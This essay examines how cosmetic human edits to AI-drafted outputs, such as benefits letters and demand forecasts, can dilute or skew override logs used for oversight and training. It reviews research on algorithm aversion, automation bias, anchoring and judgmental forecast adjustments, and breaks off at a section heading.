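# Cosmetic Overrides of AI Outputs and the Feedback Used for Oversight

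## What is a cosmetic override, and what feedback could it spoil?

Many organisations use AI systems to draft letters, forecasts or decisions that a person can change before anyone acts on them. Any such change is an override, whether it changes one word or reverses the whole output. Some overrides fix mistakes, but a cosmetic override only adjusts the style or makes the output feel more like the person's own, and leaves any error in place. Organisations that log overrides often treat them as human judgements of the system, and use them to check how well it works or to train the next version.

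A caseworker in a benefits office might receive a batch of AI-drafted letters each morning, each stating the amount a claimant will receive. She can edit the letters before sending them. In one, she replaces a stiff greeting with a kinder one. In another, she changes €600 a month to €606 because the original amount seems a little stingy. A third also offers €600, but she notices that the system used the claimant's income from a job that ended in March, so she recalculates the amount and changes it to €780. She sends most of the letters unchanged.

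The example is invented, but offices like hers are plausible. The European Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act describes one that works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and in what amount, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of generative AI in benefits adjudication. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the US states of Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that looks for problems in food-assistance cases. The national payment error rate for that programme was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, counting both overpayments and underpayments, and most of the errors were unintentional.

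The override affordance is the feature that lets the caseworker edit the output. Designers can limit what it allows, but hers has no limits. Another office might let staff change the wording but not the amount, or cap any change to the amount at 5%. Her €780 override is corrective, meaning that it responds to an error or to a fact the system lacked. The greeting and the extra €6 are cosmetic overrides.

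*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) treats every output as if the user had edited it, and calls the result an "empty edit" when the user changed nothing. The letters she leaves alone therefore become data points too, and most software records them as approval.

### Cosmetic for whom?

Whether an override is cosmetic depends on what someone wants to learn from it. An auditor checking amounts has no use for the new greeting, but a developer who wants the system to write like this caseworker would find it more useful than the €780.

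Misra and colleagues are in the developer's position. Their typical user asks for an email draft and edits it, perhaps because she prefers a certain style. They take the edit as evidence that the draft was deficient, and more editing as evidence that it was more deficient. On that view almost no edit is cosmetic, which seems right for a personal writing assistant, since the user is the authority on how her own emails should sound. The view suits the benefits office poorly. Their measure, the edit cost, counts the word fragments that the user inserted, deleted or replaced, so a rewritten greeting can easily have a higher edit cost than a change from €600 to €780.

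An overseer also can't tell cosmetic edits from corrections just by looking at where they fall. If the caseworker changes the greeting because the letter addresses the wrong person, that is a correction, and a worrying one, because the system may have mixed up two files. Her €6 change alters the number the auditor cares about, so in a log it resembles a small correction. But if €600 was right, she has introduced a small error, and if the right figure was €780, she has left nearly all of a large one. To tell these cases apart, the overseer needs her reason for the edit, which most edit boxes don't record.

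### What oversight requires

Auditors, managers and regulators look at edits to learn whether a person is overseeing the system, so it helps to define oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, gives a working definition of human oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and produces, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

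By this definition, the €780 edit is oversight and the greeting edit isn't, even though the same person made both on the same morning with the same button. The framework allows for this because it distinguishes roles, not individuals. The caseworker is a user when she improves a letter's tone and an overseer when she checks its amount. Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight does not arise incidentally. Somebody has to hold the job, with training and time for it, and an edit box alone doesn't provide any of that.

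### Where a logged edit goes

The immediate effect of the €780 figure is on the decision, which gives the claimant €180 a month more than the system proposed. Gaube and colleagues call this layer real-time oversight. How anyone classifies the edit hardly matters here, because the claimant gets the right amount.

The edit then enters the monitoring statistics. Staff who monitor the system watch for trouble by computing an override rate, the share of outputs that were changed. Regulators encourage this record-keeping. The European Commission's *Article 26* page tells organisations that deploy high-risk systems to monitor their operation and keep logs for at least six months. The *Human review* guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks for a log of every occasion on which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. Approvals,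 overrides and ratings together make up the oversight signal, the information an overseer gets from them about whether the outputs are right. Gaube and colleagues place such uses in two further layers, a systemic one, where developers watch for patterns and redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance one, where officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Neither group watches the caseworker read the outputs, so both rely mostly on the log.

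The third use is training. Developers train many language models on human feedback. Usually, annotators first compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair. The developers use many of these pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate any given response. They then optimise the language model by adjusting it until its responses get higher scores. This procedure never compares a response with the facts. If annotators tend to prefer confident prose or long answers, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation pushes the language model towards it.

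Edits are a cheap substitute for annotators, because the caseworker has already produced two versions of the same letter and a developer can mark hers as the better one. Misra and colleagues add that people who edit for their own needs care about the result, so their feedback should be reasonably good. That is plausible for someone fixing her own email, but the caseworker is writing about somebody else's money and may care mostly about finishing the batch by five o'clock. The ICO warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce errors that it would not otherwise have made.

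Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people can keep feeding edits back into a system without overseeing it, because learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". Developers collect preferences to learn what people like, but overseers need to know which outputs are wrong. A log of edits serves both purposes only to the extent that people edit outputs because they are wrong.

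### Why edits and errors come apart

There are well-known reasons why people might not do that. They have conflicting effects, which is partly why a log is hard to interpret.

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than a person would. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well business school applicants later performed. Some participants first saw 15 predictions from a statistical model alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model outperformed people in all five studies, but participants who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is because people lose confidence faster in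 an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews work in which attitudes toward algorithms vary with context and some people prefer algorithms, which is called algorithm appreciation. But aversion is common enough that designers look for remedies. One is to give people a little control, because they will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). An office could therefore end up with an edit box that was designed to make people willing to use the algorithm, rather than to catch errors.

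Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe its two usual forms. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, the caseworker doesn't open the income file because nothing on her screen flagged it. In an error of commission, the person acts on bad guidance. Here the caseworker sends out €600 even though the payslip in front of her contradicts it. In both cases, the log gains an empty edit on a faulty letter.

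Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets and a comparison group from the general public to identify a target. Respondents committed to an answer before receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise it. Because the researchers had recorded each unaided answer, they could see how the advice changed it. The cadets were less prone to both biases than the comparison group. A benefits office has no record of unaided answers, because the caseworker sees €600 before she has formed her own view. An unchanged letter may therefore mean that she checked the sum and agreed, or that she never checked it.

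The order also matters because of anchoring, the pull that a figure or draft someone has already seen has on their later judgement. The caseworker might have arrived at €780 if she had started from a blank page. Starting from €600, she may feel that something is off and settle on €650. She means this edit as a correction, and it shows the direction of the error, but it badly understates the size, and anyone who takes €650 as the true amount inherits the mistake.

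### Three kinds of harm

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the system drafts 1,000 letters, 50 of which state a wrong amount, and the caseworker corrects 30 of those and misses 20. If she makes no cosmetic changes, the log holds 30 overrides, all of which mark errors. If she also polishes 40% of the remaining 970 letters, regardless of whether their amounts are right, the log holds 418 overrides, only 38 of which are on letters drafted with a wrong amount.

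Overrides now give the overseer less information about errors. An override used to prove that the draft was wrong, but now it only raises the chance of an error from 5% to about 9%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often she overrides faulty outputs than sound ones. She overrides 76% of the faulty letters and 40% of the sound ones, so the ratio is 1.9. At a ratio of 1, an override would give no information about errors. The letters she leaves alone are as informative as before, with about 2% of them wrong in either case. If the log separates wording from amounts, an analyst can recover some of the lost information by filtering out the greeting changes, though not the €6 adjustments.

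Systematically wrong information is worse, because collecting more of it only makes people surer of a mistake. Suppose the caseworker's nudges nearly always raise the amount. A developer who trains on her edits will have many pairs in which the slightly larger amount counts as better, and the next version of the system may draft slightly larger amounts even though the original ones weren't wrong. Empty edits can mislead in the same way, because each wrong letter she sends unchanged is recorded as a correct one. The likelihood ratio can even fall below 1. If she polishes the easy letters, whose amounts are mostly right, and hurries through the complicated ones, an override becomes weak evidence that the amount was right.

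A record can falsely reassure the people who rely on it, and so harm them, even when every entry is accurate. In the made-up office, cosmetic edits raise the override rate from 3% to 42%, which a manager could reasonably take as a sign of vigilant staff. Yet 20 wrong letters go out in both versions, and in the second version eight of them have been edited by a person. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem in what the public is told, which they call "humanwashing", after greenwashing. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures readers but gives them little information about what the human does. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example in which the human does close to the bare minimum, with a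 hiring manager rejecting a candidate in one click based on an automated score.

Regulators could make the same mistake. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and must remain aware of automation bias. For systems like the benefits example, the rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An inspector can quickly confirm that the caseworker has an edit button. Awareness is much harder to establish, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how difficult this requirement will be to enforce. An inspector could easily accept a healthy-looking override rate as evidence that caseworkers meet both requirements, even if many of the overrides were cosmetic.

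The made-up office example assumes that the caseworker catches 30 of the 50 errors whether or not she also polishes letters. But polishing might make her read more closely and catch 40, or softening a greeting might make her feel she has done her part, so that she catches only 15. Arithmetic can't settle this. We need evidence on how much more often people use the small adjustments that designers allow for the sake of acceptance on faulty outputs than on sound ones, and on whether being able to make those adjustments changes how many errors people correct.

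## Why do people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust it slightly?

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants read nine facts about a real high school senior and estimated the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. (A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of those who took it.) They could also use a statistical model that analysts had built from data on thousands of students. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model used the same nine facts and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

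Participants therefore had almost no private information, meaning relevant facts that a person knows and the system doesn't. An example of private information is the caseworker's knowledge that a claimant's job had ended in March. Participants who changed a forecast were mostly weighing the same nine facts differently, and the model generally weighed them better.

### People reject an all-or-nothing choice

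Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, each of whom made 20 forecasts. They received $10 for an hour of experiments, plus a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles, and anyone off by more than 25 got no bonus. Someone who relied entirely on the model could expect a bonus of about $2.

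One group had to choose at the start whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts, which they couldn't change, or on their own. A second group had the same choice, but anyone who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. In a third group, those who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount. The remaining participants didn't have to choose. They saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

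Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten forecasts. Both groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters.

People who could change the model's forecasts freely moved them by 8.18 percentiles on average. People who couldn't change them also made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and these were 18.66 percentiles away from it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's forecast first anchored people. This helped by keeping them from making very large errors. But treating the 8-percentile adjustment as the full extent of people's disagreement with the model would understate by more than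 half how far their unprompted forecasts would have been from it.

### Two percentiles are enough

Study 2 tested how small the allowed adjustment could get before people lost interest in using the model. The researchers recruited 816 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 plus up to 50 cents for accuracy. Depending on their group, people who chose the model could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, or not at all. The last two columns below are calculated from the others by division.

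| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made | Share of the limit used | Most of a 17.5-point error that the limit could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – | – | 0% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 | 52% | 29% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 | 50% | 57% |

The differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people may be slightly sensitive to the limit, and that fewer might choose the algorithm if the limit were 1 percentile, or more if it were 20.

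This result is strange if people want to adjust the model in order to fix it. Suppose the model's forecast for a student is off by *e* points and a person may change it by at most *c* points. At best, she can reduce the error to |*e*| − *c*, or to zero if the error was smaller than the limit, so the average error can't fall by more than *c* however good her judgement is. With a limit of 2, it can fall from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and only if she moves every forecast by the full 2 points in the right direction. Participants moved theirs by 1.33, so even if every adjustment had been in the right direction, they would have removed less than 8% of the error.

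Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome and care much less about how much. The researchers had started from the idea that people can't tolerate errors they are powerless to prevent. But if people valued adjustments mainly as a way to prevent errors, cutting the limit on adjustments by 80% should have put many of them off. Participants may not have done the arithmetic, but they did know both the model's average error and their own limit.

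### What a capped change records

The same limit can hide how much a participant disagrees with the model. Suppose the model puts a student at the 40th percentile. One participant is convinced the right answer is 85, while another thinks 40 is a little low. Under the 2-point limit, both enter 42. Statisticians call it censoring when every value beyond a limit is recorded as the limit itself.

If the benefits office limited changes to 1% of the amount, the caseworker who works out that the claimant should get €780 could only raise €600 to €606, leaving the claimant €174 a month short. She would enter the same €606 when €600 merely seemed stingy to her, so nobody reading the log could tell the two cases apart. The overseer could still see the direction of the change, which is useful if she raises amounts only when they are too low, but not how large a change she wanted, which might have helped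 the overseer decide which letters to look at first.

Even changes below the limit are hard to interpret. The researchers assigned the limits at random, and nearly the same share of people chose the model under each one, so there is little reason to think that people with the 10-point limit had found worse faults in it. Yet their changes were nearly four times as large as those of people with the 2-point limit. Dietvorst and colleagues were surprised that people with the tighter limits didn't use almost all of the adjustment they were allowed. Perhaps people scaled their changes down to fit the limit, or perhaps they left some forecasts alone and changed others by the full amount allowed. In either case, the size of a change depended heavily on the limit the designer had picked.

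### After people have seen the model err

In Studies 1 and 2, people committed to a forecasting method before they had any experience with the model on this task. Those studies therefore didn't test the hardest part of the problem, since algorithm aversion sets in after people see an algorithm make mistakes. In Study 3, 818 people from Mechanical Turk made two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round.

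People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who couldn't. Those who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. The groups differed much less in their confidence that the process had performed well, and those differences could be due to chance.

Being able to adjust the model also seemed to improve people's opinion of it. Compared with the group that had to use the model unchanged, they had more confidence in it relative to themselves and judged its errors more favourably relative to their own. When they chose a method for the second round, 30% of them picked the model with no changes, against 12% of the model-only group. Dietvorst and colleagues note that the model-only group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they didn't see how badly they would have done. Some of the gap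 could come from this difference rather than from the ability to adjust.

If the edit box did increase people's trust in the model, whether that is good depends on the system. In the experiment, the added trust was sensible because the model did better than most people. But in the benefits office, some errors are visible only to someone who opens the income file, so the same added trust could lead staff to send out more wrong letters unchanged. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because its participants had no file to open.

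In the second round, people who chose the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.90 percentiles on average, and people who chose the unmodified model were off by 18.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average error was 20.25 for people who chose free adjustment and 24.50 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Because people picked these methods themselves, the more careful ones may have ended up in particular groups. The first round is a fairer test of how adjustment affects forecasts because the researchers assigned the methods. In that round, the model-only group did clearly better than the group with free adjustment. It also did slightly better than the group with the limit, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

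### The case for accepting some error

Dietvorst and colleagues concede that participants often made the model's forecasts worse. They argue that these slightly worse forecasts are still more accurate than those of a person who refuses to use the model, so allowing adjustments can reduce total error even when individual adjustments increase it.

We can gauge the strength of this argument with a rough calculation that combines the uptake from Study 2 with the second-round errors from Study 3, which had the same task and similar recruits. If nobody can change the model, 47% of people use it and are off by 18.20, while the other 53% are off by 24.50, for an overall average of 21.5. With the 10-percentile limit, 71% use the model and are off by 17.90, and the overall average falls to 19.8. For the 2-percentile limit, suppose that everyone who uses the model moves every forecast the full 2 points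 in the wrong direction. Their error rises to 20.20, but more people use the model than when nobody can change it, so the overall average is 21.6. Even the worst possible adjustments would therefore only roughly cancel the benefit of getting more people to use the model.

Two of the researchers discuss the work in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. Massey says that forecasts get worse as people add more of their own opinion, so a designer should give people only as much control as they need to accept the algorithm. Simmons points out that allowing only small adjustments also limits how much harm they can do. The two became interested in the problem partly because companies wouldn't use statistical models for hiring, even when the models gave the best advice available.

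The defence relies on the model being better than the people, and on people being free to refuse it, which many caseworkers aren't. If the office has already made the system compulsory, uptake can't increase, although resentment may still matter. Dietvorst and colleagues also accept that a tight limit may be a mistake when people have important information that the model lacks, as professional forecasters sometimes do.

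More importantly for oversight, the defence is that letting people adjust forecasts leads to better decisions, which doesn't require the adjustments to be informative about the model. The researchers knew every student's real percentile, so they could score the final forecasts directly. They didn't need the adjustments to find the model's errors, and they didn't use them to train a new model. If participants had tossed a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 2 points, the average error would have stayed almost the same, because good and bad adjustments would balance out wherever the model was off by more than 2 points. People's greater willingness to use the model would still have improved the forecasts, but the log of adjustments would have been worthless as evidence about the model. An organisation can therefore be right to let people adjust a model's output even if it would be wrong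 to use their adjustments as feedback on the model.

In the same interview, Massey describes how he and his colleagues gave university admissions staff a model that ranked applicants and let them reorder the list as they wished. Staff were sceptical at first, but over time they used the ranking almost as it was. The approach succeeded in getting staff to accept the model, but an overseer would see an override rate falling towards zero, which is as ambiguous as the caseworker's unchanged letters.

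### What kind of control do people want?

People also accept another person's forecasts more readily when they can adjust them slightly. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants either a model's forecasts or another person's. Letting participants change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69% and the share who accepted the other person's from 21% to 41%, an almost equal gain. People seem to dislike committing in advance to any source they know will sometimes be wrong.

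If people are reluctant to commit to an algorithm they don't understand, explaining it might increase uptake as much as letting them adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Their model was off by about 80 bikes on average, and half of the participants saw charts of how each factor affected its predictions. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The charts may still have had a small effect, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 1,289 participants to detect one reliably. Letting participants change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised uptake from 51.1% to 73.9%. Sele and Chugunova (2024) also found higher uptake with a human in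 the loop.

The bicycle experiment replicates the main result of Dietvorst and colleagues, but not the most surprising part, because no participant faced a limit nearly as tight as 2 percentiles. An adjustment of 50 bikes, the most allowed, could remove up to 63% of an average error of 80, so participants could reasonably have expected to correct some of the error.

The errors in the bicycle experiment also followed a different pattern, averaging 128.3 bikes when people couldn't change the model, 109.5 with the 50-bike limit and 100.0 with free adjustment. The last two don't differ significantly, and the comparison favors free adjustment because everyone in that group saw the model's predictions, while a quarter of the people offered the limit turned the model down and forecast without it. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, which Bohlen and colleagues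 take as a sign that people can find and correct its shortcomings. Some participants probably did, but over only 20 forecasts, a fair number of people making small random changes would also beat the model.

People might also be content with a say in how the algorithm is built. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) distinguishes outcome control, where people decide how a model's predictions enter the final decision, from process control, where they help decide how developers build the model. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them choose the input factors didn't. Giving people both outcome and process control was no better than giving them one, which fits the finding that a little control does about as much as a lot. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly replicated the effect of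 outcome control, and they report problems reproducing results across the two online platforms they used.

Their result on training algorithms suggests how a designer might win acceptance without filling the log with cosmetic overrides. A user who chooses the algorithm has already exercised control before she sees any output, so she may feel less need to add a personal touch to each letter. The result doesn't show whether she would actually make fewer cosmetic overrides.

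### Controls that do nothing

If a 2-percentile limit works nearly as well as a 10-percentile one, perhaps a control with no effect would work too. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings that supposedly let people adjust a social media feed in *The Illusion of Control*. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. This is a problem when users' edits are supposed to reveal faults, because a user who thinks she set the slider wrongly has no reason to report the system.

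*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, reports a larger retest that found a much smaller effect. In the retest, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake one that shuffled them, and others had no slider. In the original study, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the retest, the largest gap between any two conditions was about 0.13 points. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful even though it was fake, because the feed showed only 10 posts at a time and moving the slider let people see more.

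Hsu and colleagues also tried to find out where the remaining effect came from. Only the people who used a slider, around 30% of those who had one, were slightly more satisfied, and they also felt more in control. Hsu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. The results did not fit three other explanations well: that people enjoy clicking things, that a shuffled feed is more interesting, or that people value having a control even if they never touch it.

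Enjoying a feed for a minute is different from staking a bonus on a model, and participants in the forecasting experiments chose the model before they had changed anything. So the prospect of control can matter even if an unused slider gives little pleasure. Simmons predicts in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that passengers would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if it had some control they could use, even if they heard that nobody had ever needed it. That may be right about getting into the car. But if satisfaction afterwards depends on having used the control, as it did with the feeds, then people will use an edit box that a designer adds to gain acceptance, and their changes will be logged.

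People may accept an adjustable algorithm without overestimating what their changes achieve. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel likelier to get what they wanted. This is evidence against the idea that merely having a choice makes people feel they control the result. It doesn't rule out overconfidence, because adjusting a forecast does change the result, and people may wrongly expect the change to improve it.

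### Small edits to AI drafts

Studies of language models mostly cover people's sense of control over written output. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people who used an AI writing assistant said they felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted them, reject them, and edit or erase the text afterwards. Participants in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) also felt in control when they could adjust or undo the AI's changes to pictures. But their sense of control depended on the range of adjustment, so the indifference to limits that Dietvorst and colleagues found may not extend to creative work.

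A feeling of ownership doesn't explain that indifference very well either. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), Draxler and colleagues found that people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, and that personalising the text alone wasn't enough. If ownership drew people to an adjustable model, more of them should have chosen it when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles than when they could adjust it by up to 2.

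Still, people can feel that a text is theirs after changing very little of it. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) were almost always unhappy with the AI draft they started from. They relied heavily on AI drafts and often made only small edits, yet they reported ownership and satisfaction at the end. A developer who measured their dissatisfaction by how much they edited would have concluded that the drafts were nearly fine.

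An accepted suggestion can be just as misleading. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an assistant that pushed one side of an issue. They felt in control because they could revise the text later, which may be why they were comfortable accepting its suggestions. Some acknowledged that the suggestions could shift the content in directions they hadn't intended. One participant who disagreed with the assistant's position still accepted a few of its suggestions, while already thinking about how to delete them.

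## Do small adjustments make forecasts better?

Participants in the experiments on capped adjustment had almost no information that the model lacked, but demand planners often have information that their software lacks. They work for manufacturers and retailers, and estimate how much of each product customers will buy in the next week or month so that the company can make or order the right amount. Software produces a first forecast from past sales, usually by projecting the recent pattern forward. The planner can then change it, perhaps because the marketing department has told her about a half-price offer that the software has no record of. Anyone can later compare both forecasts with actual sales.

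Few other human overrides can be checked this way. A benefits office, for example, doesn't receive a list of the correct amounts a month later. In demand planning, planners can compare the forecast for every product with actual sales, including products whose forecasts they left alone, which makes this the best-measured record of human overrides. The record is also large because changing a statistical forecast is the most common form of judgmental forecasting in practice, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field.

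### Scoring an override

Forecast value added is the gain or loss in accuracy from a human adjustment to a forecast. Doherty (2024) describes it as a way to evaluate each point where people intervene in a forecast, so that companies can cut wasted effort. If the software forecasts *S*, the planner changes this to *F*, and the company sells *A*, the value added in units is |*S* − *A*| − |*F* − *A*|.

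*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) gives an example in which the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The software was off by 20 and the planner by 70, so her change has a value added of −50. Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment, and it always reduces accuracy. A change in the right direction can also reduce accuracy if it is too large. Raising 600 to 650 helps only if the company sells more than 625, because below that 600 is closer. In general, a change helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the software's error.

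Very small changes nearly always pass the size test, so their value depends almost entirely on direction. If the planner adds 5 units to the forecast of 600, the error shrinks by at most 5 units when sales are above 600 and grows by exactly 5 when they aren't. If she gets the direction right a share *p* of the time, the error shrinks on average by at most 5 × (2*p* − 1) units. That limit is zero if she is right half the time, and only 1 unit if she is right 60% of the time.

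### Four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain. One was a national retailer, and the others made food, medicines and cleaning products. The researchers also interviewed planners and watched the meetings where managers approved changes.

Planners at the food company changed 91% of their forecasts, while the retailer's changed about 8%. This gap may be little evidence of whose software was better, because the retailer had four planners for over 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. The 75% average that Fildes and Goodwin give can't be the share of all the forecasts. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) report that planners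 changed only 19% of 66,068 forecasts, because the retailer supplied 84% of them. At the three manufacturers, the share was about 70%. An overseer who asked for the override rate could have been given any of these figures.

Excluding the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. This overall gain was modest, but the results differed greatly between raising forecasts and lowering them. The table below gives errors as a percentage of actual sales. The figures come from the 2006 version, which excluded the most extreme 2% of values from its averages.

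| | Number of forecasts | Average error: software | Average error: final | Median error: software | Median error: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
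| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy by every measure. When the manufacturers' planners raised one, the median error fell but the average error rose, which suggests that very bad increases outweighed a larger number of mildly useful ones. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that removing half of these would have improved accuracy by 7 points.

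They blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. The evidence doesn't fit well with a kinder explanation, bad timing, where the planner is right about a promotion but expects its effect a month too early. If timing were the problem, the next change to the same product should rarely be wrong-sided, but 43% of the increases that planners made straight after a wrong-sided change were wrong-sided too.

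The forecasts that planners left unchanged had a clearly lower median error than the ones they changed, so planners were, on the whole, choosing the right ones to change. But at the manufacturers, the unchanged forecasts had an average error of 60.5%, and repeating the previous month's sales would have reduced it to 37.5%. Planners must have left a few very inaccurate forecasts unchanged.

### Does a bigger change mean better information?

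Fildes and colleagues tested whether the size of a change matters by splitting each company's changes at the median size, separately for increases and decreases. They then counted how often planners had moved the software's forecast in the direction of actual sales.

| | Small increase | Large increase | Small decrease | Large decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
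| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

The median increase at the manufacturers was about 20% of the forecast, so raising 600 to 650 counts as "small", and so would many changes that a planner had thought hard about. The caseworker's extra €6 on a €600 payment is a 1% change. The small group includes changes of that size too, but these figures don't report their results separately.

Still, the gap between small and large adjustments is wide. If right and wrong changes are about equally large, a manufacturer's planner who makes a small increase of 50 units gains at most 5 units of accuracy on average (55% minus 45%, times 50), while the retailer's planner loses at least 14.

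A rough calculation from the manufacturers' counts suggests that the direction of a small change gives an overseer only weak evidence about which way the software was wrong. Among forecasts with a small change, planners had raised 64% of those that proved too low and 46% of those that proved too high, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. For large changes, the shares were 81% and 28%, a ratio of 2.9.

Fildes and Goodwin explain the difference by the risk of blame. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if the stock doesn't sell, so she is unlikely to do it without reliable information about something the software can't foresee. She risks much less by adding 2%. This explanation is sensible, but nobody measured how reliable the planners' information was. The 2006 version uses the size of a change as a stand-in for reliability, on the assumption that planners make large changes only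 when they trust what they have heard. Large changes might also get the direction right because planners make them where the software's forecast is obviously far off.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a series of studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos at a British healthcare company, where large adjustments also helped more often than small ones. In the four companies, adjustments in the same direction as the latest sales movement reduced the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and 12.1 points after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference.

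Fildes and colleagues concluded that banning small changes was unlikely to make forecasts more accurate. They tested a ban by cancelling the smaller half of all changes in data they had held back from the rest of the analysis. For the manufacturers, the average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% on raised forecasts and from 29.8% to 36.0% on lowered ones, though the median error on raised forecasts fell slightly. A ban on small changes would leave in place the large increases, which did the most damage, and would cancel many small decreases that were in the right direction.

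Small changes "often damaged accuracy", according to the 2009 abstract, but a small change can't damage it much. The stronger objection is the staff time involved. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours.

### Why planners tweak

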